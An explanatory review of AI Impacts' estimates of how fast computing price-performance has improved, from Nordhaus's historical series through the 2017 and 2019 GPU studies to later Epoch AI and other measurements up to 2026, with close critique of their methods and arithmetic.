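# AI Impacts' estimates of trends in the cost of computing

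## The long-run estimate: how fast computing has become cheaper since the 1940s

AI Impacts is a research group that studies when advanced artificial intelligence might arrive and what would follow. Between 2015 and 2020 it published pages on the price of computing, which many AI forecasts use as an input. Its *Index of articles about hardware* also lists pages on processing speed, communication, storage, electrical efficiency and the computing power of the human brain. AI Impacts found that the amount of computation a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every four years in recent decades, but that from about the late 2000s, on standard measures, it grew tenfold roughly every 10 to 17 years.

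AI Impacts' estimates use two units of computing speed. FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a computer does arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part. A gigaFLOPS is a billion FLOPS. MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, is an older and looser unit, because an instruction can be almost any step a processor takes. Price-performance is the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys, for example FLOPS per dollar. It has grown so much that people measure its growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Its 10x time is the number of years it takes to grow tenfold.

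The speed of a chip depends on how one measures it. Theoretical peak performance is calculated from the chip's specifications, and real programs rarely reach it. A benchmark is a test program that times actual work. Speed also depends on the length of the numbers, since many chips do arithmetic faster on 16-bit numbers (half precision, or FP16) than on 32-bit numbers (single precision, or FP32). Machine learning consists largely of fused multiply-adds, which combine a multiplication and an addition in one step. In 2017 the chipmaker Nvidia introduced tensor cores, parts of a chip that do many fused multiply-adds at once. A chip's price can mean either the release price, which the maker recommends at launch, or the active price, at which the chip later sells.

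Sources state rates of progress in several forms, and two formulas convert between them:

- doubling time = 0.301 × 10x time
- yearly growth = 10^(1 / 10x time) − 1, with the 10x time in years

| 10x time | Doubling time | Yearly growth | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.2 years | 78% | 316-fold |
| 7.7 years | 2.3 years | 35% | 20-fold |
| 17 years | 5.1 years | 14.5% | 4-fold |

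### The four sources

The long-run estimate appears in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). The group compared four existing efforts and collected no new data for it.

The oldest is by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, gathered prices and speeds for 107 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of his day. To put them all on one scale he needed a unit that even an adding machine has, and for the early devices he borrowed a formula from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

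computer power = (6 + log₂ memory + word length) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

Nordhaus scored early machines higher if they handled longer numbers and if they added and multiplied faster, with addition counting seven times as much as multiplication. For later machines he used benchmarks, and he joined the results into one series. His cost figure covers interest, depreciation and running costs, based on 2,000 hours of use a year, so it differs a little from the purchase price that the other sources use.

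He found almost no progress before 1940 and average growth of 55% a year from then until 2001, which is a tenfold increase every 5.3 years. AI Impacts read his chart as showing growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% a year after 1980, or a tenfold increase every four years.

Versions of Nordhaus's paper give different percentages, mostly because they express rates of change differently. The July 2001 draft put progress after 1980 at 58% a year. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, explained that a regression coefficient of 0.572 is a continuously compounded rate, equal to 77% growth over a full year, and that 80% growth in computing per dollar is only a 44% fall in price. The final version, Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, covers 253 devices and gives continuously compounded price declines of 37% a year for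 1945–1980 and 64% after 1980. At those rates, prices fall tenfold in 6.2 and 3.6 years respectively, so the revisions changed the result fairly little.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made the second estimate in 2008, for a roadmap on whole brain emulation (simulating a brain in detail on a computer). They used a list of processor prices compiled by John McCallum and converted the prices to 2007 dollars. AI Impacts reports that they found MIPS per dollar growing tenfold every 5.6 years (95% interval 5.3 to 5.9) and FLOPS per dollar every 7.7 years (95% interval 6.5 to 9.2). They calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, or refitting the trend to many random resamples of the data. For FLOPS they used LINPACK, a benchmark that times the solution of a large set of linear equations. Like Nordhaus, they found that growth was slow in the 1970s and 1980s and then sped up, with MIPS per dollar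 most recently growing tenfold every 3.5 years.

The third source is *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), a post by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The post extends Koh and Magee's series on MIPS per dollar with figures from hardware websites and adjusts it for inflation. AI Impacts found that MIPS per dollar in the extended series grew by 14.2 orders of magnitude over 74 years, or one every 5.2 years. Between 2000 and 2014 the logarithm of MIPS per dollar rose from about −0.7 to 2.8, a gain of 3.5 orders of magnitude, or one every four years. Muehlhauser and Rieber doubted that this pace would last. They cited "dark silicon", the problem that a chip cannot power all its transistors at once without overheating, and showed that memory per dollar was already improving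 more slowly than before.

The last source is a Wikipedia table of what a gigaFLOPS cost in different years. Its rule was to list the cheapest hardware that could reach one gigaFLOPS or, for years when no single machine could, the cost of enough machines to add up to one. AI Impacts used the March 2015 version of the table and found that the price fell by 14 orders of magnitude in 54 years, or one every 3.9 years. From 1997 to 2015 it fell by 5.7 orders of magnitude in 18 years, or one every 3.2 years.

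### Why there are three rates

AI Impacts estimated from these four sources that computing power per dollar grew tenfold every four years over the last quarter century, measured in either FLOPS or MIPS. It estimated that the same growth took five years on average since the 1940s when measured in MIPS, and 7.7 years when measured in FLOPS.

The long-run average differs from the recent one because it includes the 1960s and 1970s, when progress was slower. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues tested six series from the Koh and Magee data, including speed of computation, and could reject steady exponential growth in every one. Over long enough spans, improvement was faster than exponential. A single rate for "since the 1940s" therefore averages over quite different periods and is a poor guide to any particular decade.

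AI Impacts had to choose between two estimates of how long FLOPS per dollar has taken to grow tenfold over the long run, four years from Wikipedia and 7.7 years from Sandberg and Bostrom. It chose 7.7 because Wikipedia's table had only two entries from before 1990, while Sandberg and Bostrom, by AI Impacts' account, had hundreds.

The choice of baseline affects how much progress appears to have slowed. If computing has recently taken 12 years to become ten times cheaper, progress has slowed by a factor of three against a baseline of four years, but only about 1.6 against a baseline of 7.7 years.

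### How solid the baseline is

The three estimates of about five years for MIPS (5, 5 and 5.6 years) are not independent, and it is probably fair to count them as two findings. Nordhaus's 2001 data and the Koh and Magee series both rely heavily on Moravec's figures. Nordhaus later found that those figures had little documentation and some errors, and he began checking them against original sources. His later versions also took recent machines from McCallum's list, which Sandberg and Bostrom also used.

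The units are also a problem. MIPS doesn't specify how long the numbers are or what the instructions do, and Nordhaus compared it to rating an engine by its revolutions per minute. Many MIPS ratings are a benchmark score divided by the score of the VAX 11/780, which counts as 1 MIPS by convention. The choice of benchmark also affects the estimate. For 1992–2002, Nordhaus found that performance per dollar grew at a continuously compounded rate of 52% a year on a test built around ordinary office programs and 62% on his own index. At those rates, a tenfold improvement takes 4.4 and 3.7 years respectively, a difference that doesn't matter for a rough estimate of about four years.

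The Wikipedia table is the weakest of the four, and AI Impacts called it dubious. Many entries had no usable citation. The group spent about half an hour trying and failing to confirm the 2015 price, which was less than a tenth of any other price it could find. If that price was too low by a factor of ten and the other entries were right, prices fell by 4.7 orders of magnitude from 1997 to 2015, rather than 5.7. A tenfold fall then took 3.8 years on average instead of 3.2, and yearly growth in computing per dollar was 82% instead of 107%.

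That correction happens to help AI Impacts' case. The group wrote that all four recent estimates lay between 3.5 and 4 years, but the table's figure for the period since 1997 was 3.2 years. Only the figure for the whole span, 3.9 years, fits that range, and much of that span is not recent.

The figure for the whole period also has problems. AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* reproduces the table as of November 2017, where the 1961 entry is about 2,400 IBM 7030 supercomputers costing $145.5 billion in 2013 dollars. The drop from that price to $0.08 in January 2015 is 12.3 orders of magnitude, or one every 4.4 years. A drop of 14 orders would require a 1961 price of around $8 trillion, so an editor presumably changed the entry between the two copies. The table also mixes theoretical peak speeds with measured ones, and its later entries are mostly systems built around GPUs (graphics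 processing units, chips first made for video games). AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* found ordinary processors expensive compared with GPUs, so the table's shift to GPUs adds a one-time price drop to the long-run trend.

AI Impacts' own price check was also questionable. In April 2015, the cheapest hardware it could find cost about $3 per gigaFLOPS, nearly 40 times Wikipedia's price of $0.08. But AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018) reports that later records showed prices below $1 from 2008 onwards, a discrepancy the group could not explain. Wikipedia's price may therefore have been less wrong than it seemed in 2015. Each tenfold fall in price since 1997 could have taken an average of anywhere from 3.2 years, if $0.08 was right, to 4.3 years, if $3 was.

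AI Impacts preferred the 7.7-year estimate because of its number of early data points, but that reason looks weak. McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003* lists 127 machines up to 1982. Only five have a LINPACK speed, and only three of those also have a price: the CDC 6600 of 1964, an IBM mainframe of 1973 and the Cray-1 of 1978. At the listed prices, the 1973 machine delivers about a quarter of the FLOPS per dollar of the 1964 one. The list has plenty of early entries for MIPS, but its FLOPS series has very few entries before the 1980s and none from the 1940s or 1950s, so "since the 1940s" overstates how far back that series goes.

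Sandberg and Bostrom's other results are also slightly at odds with the 7.7-year figure. They found that across machines FLOPS grew as MIPS to the power 0.89. If the same held per dollar (a rough assumption, since machine prices changed as well), a 10x time of 5.6 years for MIPS would imply about 6.3 years for FLOPS, just below their interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years. *Trends in GPU price performance*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, nonetheless lists 7.7 years as the historical rate for ordinary processors and credits it to AI Impacts.

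The four-year rate for "the last quarter of a century" is based on little data for the most recent years. The data in Nordhaus's 2001 paper end in 2001, and only the Wikipedia table and Muehlhauser and Rieber's series have data after 2002. AI Impacts noticed that Muehlhauser and Rieber's series seemed to drop off sharply in its last few years and appeared to contain only ordinary processors.

The page now also lists a fourth, slower rate near the top, ten times every 10 to 16 years over "the past 6-8 years". AI Impacts added this rate after the 2015 estimate, taking it from its *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), which uses data from about 2011 to 2017. The page gives June 2022 as the date of its latest edit.

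The old sources were too noisy to settle whether progress had slowed. AI Impacts explained in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* that very noisy data are good enough to measure a trend spanning ten or fifteen orders of magnitude. An error of one order of magnitude at the end of Muehlhauser and Rieber's series would change its 10x time only from 5.2 years to 5.6. But at a 10x time of 12 years, six years of progress amount to half an order of magnitude, and the same error would be twice as large as the progress being measured.

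## The recent estimates: the 2017 and 2019 studies of graphics chips

In 2017 AI Impacts set out to check whether the four-year rate still held. The old series were too noisy for this, since even much smaller errors can distort a rate measured over a few years. If the true 10x time is 12 years and the last price in a six-year series is wrong by a factor of two, the measured 10x time could be either 7.5 or 30 years, depending on the direction of the error.

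AI Impacts found little data that was accurate enough. It looked for machines with both a release price and a measured speed, preferably on LINPACK, but could not find release prices for many of them. Sources used different benchmarks, and some listed a number of "FLOPS" without explanation. In two cases, the same benchmark gave substantially different results for the same machines at different times, apparently because someone had updated the test.

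### Why graphics chips

AI Impacts wanted to track the cheapest computation on sale, so it first compared the main ways of buying it. These are the prices that AI Impacts found around the end of 2017:

| Hardware | Price per gigaFLOPS | How the speed was obtained |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs (single precision) | $0.03–0.30 | Theoretical peak |
| Ordinary processors (CPUs) | $0.71 | Benchmark |
| Google's TPUs (chips for machine learning) | $0.95 | Unclear |
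| Top supercomputers | $2.94 | Benchmark |
| Rented cloud computing, over three years | $158 | Benchmark |

The comparison is rough. AI Impacts thought that peak speeds for GPUs were from slightly optimistic to ten times too high, and the top of the GPU range allows for that. Results from different versions of the CPU benchmark differed by a factor of five. The GPU price also leaves out the rest of the computer, including the CPU that a GPU needs to run. Still, GPUs looked cheapest even at $0.30, and the gap to cloud computing was far too large for such errors to explain. GPUs are fast only at regular calculations that they can do in parallel. This makes them unsuitable for many programs, but machine learning had come to rely on GPUs. AI Impacts therefore measured the recent trend for GPUs alone.

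### The 2017 study

AI Impacts took its first dataset from Wikipedia's lists of GPUs by Nvidia and AMD, the two leading makers, and of Intel's similar Xeon Phi processors. The dataset gives theoretical peak speed in single precision and what appear to be launch prices. AI Impacts checked only a few of the prices and left out many chips with no listed price. It estimated the trend from the chart, where the best price-performance had risen by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten. At those rates, price-performance improves tenfold every 10 to 16 years, which is the published range. AI Impacts assumed that the ratio of peak speed to real speed stays roughly constant and so does not affect the trend.

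In double precision (64-bit numbers), the same chips' performance per dollar did not improve for five years and even fell markedly. AI Impacts disregarded this because some of the chips ran double precision up to 32 times more slowly than single precision, and the group guessed that makers were sacrificing double-precision speed to improve single-precision speed. That seems reasonable, but the same reasoning would later apply to single precision, once buyers wanted chips that were fast at half precision.

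The second dataset came from Passmark, a website that publishes scores from its own benchmark along with current prices. AI Impacts collected archived copies of Passmark's list of the GPUs with the best performance per dollar. Each copy uses the prices from its own date, so older chips are rated at their reduced prices. AI Impacts was suspicious of the best scores because they appeared on the lists and then disappeared, while a real bargain in 2012 should still have been available in 2013. It therefore tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50, which is roughly the third-best chip. Performance per dollar at that level doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold every 12 years.

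The two datasets support each other to some extent, because one pairs specifications with launch prices and the other pairs benchmark scores with current prices. But AI Impacts knew little about what Passmark's benchmark measured.

Katja Grace (2017), who announced the results for AI Impacts, called the finding of a slowdown tentative and expected that some errors remained. The group had often got an unbelievable answer and then searched for the mistake behind it. AI Impacts warned that mistakes that produce believable answers are likely to survive this process. It's hard to tell which way that would push the estimate, because the researchers knew the four-year trend but had also read that processor clock speeds and Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) had slowed.

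Grace also found that hardware in 2017 was often much cheaper than past trends predicted, though sometimes it looked more expensive. For example, at the four-year rate, AI Impacts' April 2015 price of $3 per gigaFLOPS should have fallen to about $0.68 by November 2017, but the group now found GPUs at $0.03 to $0.30. These prices would imply that progress had sped up. Grace suggested that the group might have converted badly between measures, missed a period of faster growth or overlooked some errors. AI Impacts did not believe that prices had fallen so far in two years and attributed the gap to "error and noise".

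This doesn't refute the 12-year estimate, because the trend is still right if every price in a series is wrong by the same factor. But it does mean one can't simply join the new series to the old ones and look for a change in the trend.

### The 2019 analysis

AI Impacts revisited the question with more data in *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS*. Asya Bergal was the primary author. It came out in March 2020, although Epoch AI cites it as a 2019 work. It covers theoretical peak speed in three forms: single precision, half precision, and half-precision fused multiply-adds, which include those performed by tensor cores.

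Bergal began with release prices, adjusted for inflation, for GPUs she found in Wikipedia's lists and through web searches for popular models. She then tracked the lowest price per FLOPS that any chip had reached so far, at 10-day steps. In single precision, this price fell by about 17% a year from late 2007, a rate at which it would fall tenfold in 12.5 years. She left out the first data point of 2007 because she suspected that cheaper chips already existed and that the steep drop after it came from missing data.

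Many popular GPUs were missing from the list, so she might have missed a cheaper one. The lowest release price she had was still the $0.03 per gigaFLOPS from 2017. AI Impacts offered $20 to anyone in a Facebook group of about 750 people who could find a GPU that beat it, and reported after two months that nobody had claimed the money. This was a cheap and sensible check, but it only tested the recent end of the series. If the list lacked a cheaper GPU from 2008, the measured trend would be too steep, and the bounty could not have revealed it.

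For active prices the procedure was more elaborate:

1. Bergal took 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs from Passmark, covering 2011 to early 2020, and matched them with peak speeds from TechPowerUp, a website that lists chip specifications.
2. She converted the prices to 2019 dollars using the consumer price index and divided each one by the chip's speed.
3. She divided the data into short windows and removed the cheapest 5% in each. The windows were 10 days long for single precision and 30 days for half precision, where she had less data.
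4. She took the lowest remaining price per FLOPS in each window.
5. She fitted an exponential trend to these minimums, which amounts to drawing a straight line through their logarithms.
6. She estimated 95% intervals by bootstrapping.

The third step deals with GPUs that briefly appear at very low prices. Spot checks suggested that these prices applied only to single cards or small batches, and a discount on a few cards has no effect on AI progress.

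The table gives the 10x times in years. The release-price series start in November 2007 for single precision and September 2014 for half precision. The active-price series start in March 2011 for single precision and January 2015 for half precision. All the series run to January 2020, except in the column that stops at the end of 2016.

| Number format | Release prices | Active prices (95% interval) | Active prices to end of 2016 | Headline estimate |
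|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 12.5 | 17 (16.3–18.1) | 16 | 17 |
| Half precision | 8 | 10 (8.8–11) | 8 | 10 |
| Half-precision fused multiply-add | 4 | 4.5 (4–5.2) | – | 5 |

Epoch AI lists slightly different 10x times for the same analysis, at 14.7, 10 and 6.1 years.

### Active prices and the mining boom

AI Impacts based its headline estimates on active prices because they are closer to what people paid. Release prices don't reflect later price drops, and some popular GPUs are old.

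The choice between release and active prices matters most for single precision, where the 10x time is 12.5 years with release prices and 17 years with active prices. Part of the difference comes from the starting dates, since release prices from 2011 onwards give 13.5 years. Another part probably comes from the active series starting at a lower price, which left it less far to fall. In early 2011 the lowest active price per FLOPS was about a quarter below the lowest release price. It belonged to AMD's Radeon HD 5850, which had launched at $259 and was selling for about $185. Bergal confirmed that this price fitted the ones around it.

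Active prices also respond more to changes in demand. GPU prices rose in 2017, which AI Impacts attributed to cryptocurrency miners buying the chips in large numbers. Bergal refitted the trend without the data after 2016 to check whether this had distorted it. The 10x time for single precision fell from 17 years to 16, so mining explains very little of the slow rate. The text gives the period for this check as 2011–2016, but a footnote in AI Impacts' original version gives it as "2015 to 2016", which would make the test much weaker.

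The half-precision version of the check contains an arithmetic slip. AI Impacts states that prices fell by around 14% a year in 2015 and 2016, and that this gives a 10x time of about 8 years. The formula is:

10x time = −1 ÷ log₁₀(1 − yearly fall)

A yearly fall of 14% implies a 10x time of about 15 years, while a 10x time of 8 years needs a yearly fall of about 25%. The other percentages on the page match their 10x times to within rounding. The summary table repeats the 8-year figure, so the 14% is probably the mistake. If the 14% is correct, half-precision prices fell more slowly before the mining boom than over the whole period, and AI Impacts could not call the two trends similar. Two years of data can't support much of a conclusion either way.

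### How far to trust the intervals

The interval of 16.3 to 18.1 years for single precision is narrow, but bootstrapping only measures the scatter of the data around the trend. It can't detect a fault in the data source, and almost all of the active prices came from Passmark. Passmark seems to take its prices from Amazon, Newegg and eBay, probably only their American sites. The data don't include how many GPUs were available at each price or the bulk prices companies pay, which probably matter more for AI. The analysis also excludes electricity and other running costs.

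Bergal also had 319,147 prices for 284 GPUs between 2013 and 2018, from the data-sharing site Kaggle. These gave a 10x time of about 12 years on their own, far outside the interval, and about 16 years when combined with the Passmark data. She had good reason to distrust the Kaggle data, which included very cheap sales in 2014 of a card released in 2016. But using a different source and a shorter period changed the estimate by five years, which is a better guide to the uncertainty than an interval less than two years wide.

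AI Impacts also assumed that prices fell exponentially. A straight line fitted the single-precision prices about as well, but AI Impacts chose an exponential because computing prices had followed one in the past. At a 10x time of 17 years, prices fell only 3.3-fold from 2011 to 2020, too little to tell the two shapes apart.

### Were half-precision chips only catching up?

The price of half-precision FLOPS fell faster than that of single-precision FLOPS, and the price of fused multiply-adds fell faster still. AI Impacts suggested that half precision may have been "catching up" as makers gave it more of the chip. Three people, one of them an Nvidia employee, told the group that circuits for one kind of arithmetic take space from the others. If so, this change made half-precision prices fall faster, and single-precision prices fall more slowly, than improvements in the underlying technology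 alone would have. AI Impacts had given the same explanation in 2017 for the decline of double precision.

The rate for fused multiply-adds also depends heavily on the arrival of tensor cores. According to AI Impacts, certain GPUs with tensor cores improved on existing chips by about half an order of magnitude. At a 10x time of 4.5 years, total progress over the five years of data was about 1.1 orders of magnitude, so tensor cores may account for nearly half of it. Without that jump, the 10x time would be roughly 8 years. Epoch AI also objects that the trend rests on only nine data points.

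Tensor cores also cast doubt on the assumption that real speed is a constant share of peak speed. AI Impacts quotes the engineer Grigory Sapunov, who knew of nobody getting close to the cores' advertised peak of 120 trillion operations per second on real tasks. The price of computing on real tasks may therefore have fallen more slowly than the five-year estimate implies.

In her 2020 talk *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, Bergal estimated that GPU price-performance grew about 1.2-fold a year from 2012 to 2016. From 2016 to 2020, when companies began to design hardware for deep learning, she put it at 1.5-fold to 3-fold. She argued that gains from specialization must eventually end, because they come from rearranging a chip to suit one task and involve no fundamental advance. She expected progress to fall back towards Moore's law afterwards.

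### Where the slowdown appears

Neither the 2017 study, which used two datasets, nor the 2019 study found a slowdown in its own data. In the 2019 analysis, the lowest release price for single precision had not improved since 2017, but it had also stood still between early 2009 and 2011 before falling again. Each series shows fairly steady progress at a slow rate. That rate is a slowdown only in comparison with the four-year rate, which AI Impacts had taken from series that mostly covered ordinary processors and measured them in MIPS or with other benchmarks.

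The gap could mean that progress slowed before the new series began, so that the series cover only the slow period. Or peak speed per dollar for GPUs may simply grow more slowly than the older measures did, without any slowdown over time. Telling these apart would require a single measure that runs from the 1990s to the late 2010s, and neither study had one. AI Impacts allowed that the different measures might explain the different rates, though Grace thought they probably didn't.

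Wikipedia's list of gigaFLOPS prices covers both periods and seems to show no slowdown. Using the November 2017 version, AI Impacts found that prices fell tenfold about every five years and had continued to do so recently. But the list's entries use different number formats. The August 2012 price, $0.75, is based on the double-precision speed of a machine with four AMD GPUs, while the October 2017 price, $0.03, is based on the half-precision speed of a machine with three. These prices give a 10x time of 3.7 years. Using single-precision speeds for both machines gives prices of about $0.19 and $0.054, and a 10x time of 9.6 years. Two machines are too few to establish a trend, but the recalculated figure is close to the range from the 2017 study, so most of the apparent disagreement disappears.

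The list's shift to GPUs also brought a large one-time gain. The list's price fell from $52 in August 2007, for a small cluster, to $1.80 in March 2011, for a cluster of gaming hardware, a 10x time of about 2.5 years. Bergal cites Nvidia's estimate that moving from CPUs to GPUs made at least one machine-learning task 35 times faster. At a 10x time of four years, a 35-fold gain takes about six years. A series that covers only GPUs omits this gain, and one that covers only single precision also omits the later moves to half precision and tensor cores. Someone who bought whatever was cheapest for machine learning would have seen much faster progress than a 10x time of 17 years.

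These changes of hardware can't explain the whole gap, though, because Nordhaus's series contained no GPUs and still showed the four-year rate after 1980. The rate for ordinary processors may also have dropped. Bergal estimated that their price-performance grew 1.4-fold a year until around 2008 and 1.1-fold a year after that. A tenfold improvement would take about 7 years at the first rate and 24 at the second. If she is right, a real slowdown happened at about the time the GPU data begin. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), which also used archived Passmark prices, dates the slowdown later, to the mid-2010s.

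## Was the slowdown real? Later measurements up to 2026

Several groups have since measured GPU price-performance with more chips, or over more years, than AI Impacts had. Over their full periods, all of their estimates of the time for computing speed per dollar to grow tenfold fall between the old figure of four years and AI Impacts' 17 years for single precision. So progress seems to have slowed, but by much less than the 17-year figure implies.

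### Studies from 2018 to 2023

The fastest of the early estimates came from the Median Group, a small research group, in 2018. It used data on 223 Nvidia and AMD GPUs and found that single-precision FLOPS per dollar doubled every 1.5 years, or grew tenfold every 5 years. Readers disputed its curve fitting. The group had fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the data, but it weighted each GPU by the square root of its FLOPS per dollar because the data did not look like a straight line. A GPU with 100 times the FLOPS per dollar of another therefore counted ten times as much, so the newest chips largely determined the slope. Epoch AI later found problems in the group's estimates, and the group corrected them.

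In 2022 Epoch AI merged the Median Group's data with a larger dataset and kept 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. It dropped older chips because most had no comparable speed figures and they predated general-purpose computing on GPUs. Across all 470 GPUs, single-precision FLOPS per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). Doubling took 2.95 years for the GPUs that offered the best value in each month, and 2.07 years for 26 GPUs common in machine-learning research. Epoch AI suspected that the faster doubling in the machine-learning group partly reflected a change in buying habits, since the older GPUs in that group were middling value for their time and the recent ones were among the best.

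Epoch AI also found that half-precision performance per dollar doubled every 2.3 years, hardly faster than single precision. It fairly objected to Bergal's faster trend for fused multiply-adds, which rested on nine data points. But Epoch AI's own half-precision interval ran from 1.69 to 3.62 years, which includes the 1.8 years it listed for her. A co-author of the study later commented that single precision had been the wrong measure for modern machine learning, because it ignores tensor cores and shorter number formats, and that the team had known this at the time.

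Single-precision measurements leave out the speed gained from lower-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports that on chips for machine learning, half-precision arithmetic on tensor cores ran about 8 times faster on average than single-precision arithmetic on the same chip. On Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, it ran about 15 times faster.

### The evidence from 2026

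*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) has the longest series. It includes specifications for 102 Nvidia datacenter chips released from 2007 to 2025 and launch prices for about two-thirds of them. Performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year in half precision and 31.3% in single precision.

Both series switch to tensor cores as soon as a chip has them. Nvidia's datacenter chips had no half-precision circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used single-precision speeds for the earlier years. Their half-precision trend therefore includes the whole jump from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to tensor cores. From 2020 the single-precision trend relies on TF32, a tensor-core format that Epoch AI describes as 19 bits long, and a strict 32-bit series would have grown more slowly.

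Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its main memory, improved far less. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth per dollar grew by 4.6% to 7.8% a year, depending on the type of memory. At those rates, a tenfold gain takes 31 to 51 years. Programs that spend much of their time waiting for data have probably gained much less per dollar than the FLOPS figures suggest.

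Still, FLOPS can also understate progress. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), Jason Li of Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOPS. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li then found that total capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. These are totals, not amounts per dollar, but they mean that each unit of peak computing speed could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

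Epoch AI's 2026 analysis follows the money. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it adds up the speed of all the AI chips sold and divides by what they cost:

performance per dollar = sum of (speed × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Speed here means peak operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long counts as no faster. On this measure, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%). Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most of the spending. The data contain only one such change of chip generation, so the 49% average is weak evidence about the long run.

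American export controls also held the average down. Nvidia designed its H20 chip mainly for export to China under these controls. In Epoch AI's data, the H20 gave about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and accounted for about a tenth of spending in the second quarter of 2024.

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a paper on the cost of AI-generated content, fits two trends to Epoch AI's data on datacenter GPUs. The price of half-precision speed fell by 30% a year. The price fell by 41% a year when calculated using the shortest number format that each chip's tensor cores support.

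The table converts all of these results to 10x times.

| Source | What it measures, per dollar | Period | 10x time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Single precision, lowest active price | 2011–2020 | 17 |
| AI Impacts | Single precision, lowest release price | 2007–2020 | 12.5 |
| Median Group | Single precision | Up to 2018 | 5.0 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Single precision, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 8.2 |
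| Epoch AI, 2022 | Single precision, best value each month | 2006–2021 | 9.8 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Single precision, machine-learning GPUs | 2006–2021 | 6.9 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Half precision | 2007–2025 | 6.7 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Single precision, including TF32 | 2007–2025 | 8.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Memory bandwidth | 2007–2025 | 31–51 |
| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | Half precision | Up to 2025 | 6.5 |
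| *To Store or To Regenerate?* | Shortest format available | Up to 2025 | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Bit-adjusted speed, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 5.8 |

### Why the estimates differ

Number format probably matters most. At AI Impacts' release-price rate of a tenfold increase every 12.5 years, single-precision performance per dollar would have grown about 27-fold from 2007 to 2025. Multiplying that by the 8-fold to 15-fold advantage of half precision on tensor cores shortens the time for a tenfold increase to between 7 and 8 years, close to the 6.7 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues reported. This rough calculation mixes gaming cards with datacenter chips, but it shows that the two results needn't conflict. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* still charts single-precision figures, with a warning that AI training typically uses faster formats.

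Programs that can use shorter number formats do benefit from them, but these gains can't continue for long, since chips already do arithmetic on 4-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues expect diminishing returns from shorter formats and from joining several chips into one, and they doubt that the rates they measured will last.

The choice of chips also affects the estimates. AI Impacts tracked the cheapest computation on sale, while Epoch AI's main 2022 trend includes GPUs whether or not they were good value. Epoch AI's best-each-month series is the closest match to AI Impacts' series of lowest release prices. The 10x time is 9.8 years in Epoch AI's series and 12.5 years in AI Impacts', a much smaller gap than between the headline figures of 8.2 and 17 years. The remaining gap probably isn't all noise, because the upper end of Epoch AI's 95% interval is 11.7 years. But some of it may come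 from the different periods covered. AI Impacts' data end in January 2020, after more than two years without a new record low, while Epoch AI's extend into 2021 and include the GPUs that Nvidia launched in 2020.

Epoch AI lists 14.7 years for Bergal's single-precision trend. That is about halfway between her figures of 12.5 years for release prices and 17 years for active prices, so Epoch AI may have averaged them. But averaging her half-precision figures would give 9 years, and Epoch AI lists 10.

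Prices depend on the seller as well as the technology. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. This is partly because Google pays its manufacturing partners for the chips, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15% from early next year*, puts Nvidia's gross margin at about 75%. Pan Lingfei, writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in 2026, reports that the margin had risen by 15 to 20 percentage points over several years. After such a rise, a chip that cost the same to make would sell for 1.6 to 1.8 times as much. Some of the slow growth in performance per dollar therefore comes from Nvidia's market power rather than hardware limits.

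Recent price rises will affect measurements that extend past 2025. Stanciuc reports that a memory shortage will make many servers with Nvidia's AI chips over 15% more expensive from early 2027, and that Amazon's cloud business has raised its GPU prices by 20%. Jeong Seung-pil (2026), writing for the South Korean site iNews24, reports that the cost of renting the older H100 chip also rose, by 22% in a month, to $3.28 an hour. At 49% growth a year, a 15% price rise cancels about four months of progress. That would have little effect on a trend fitted to a decade of data, but it could distort one fitted to two or three years, as AI Impacts feared the mining boom had done.

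Inflation has a smaller effect. Del Sozzo and colleagues used unadjusted prices, which makes progress look slower than it would in constant dollars. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, adjusting for inflation raises growth from 45% to 49% a year and cuts the time for a tenfold improvement from 6.2 to 5.8 years. Researchers differ on which index to use. Our World in Data uses consumer prices, which show what else the money could have bought, while Epoch AI has used a producer price index for the data industry in another comparison.

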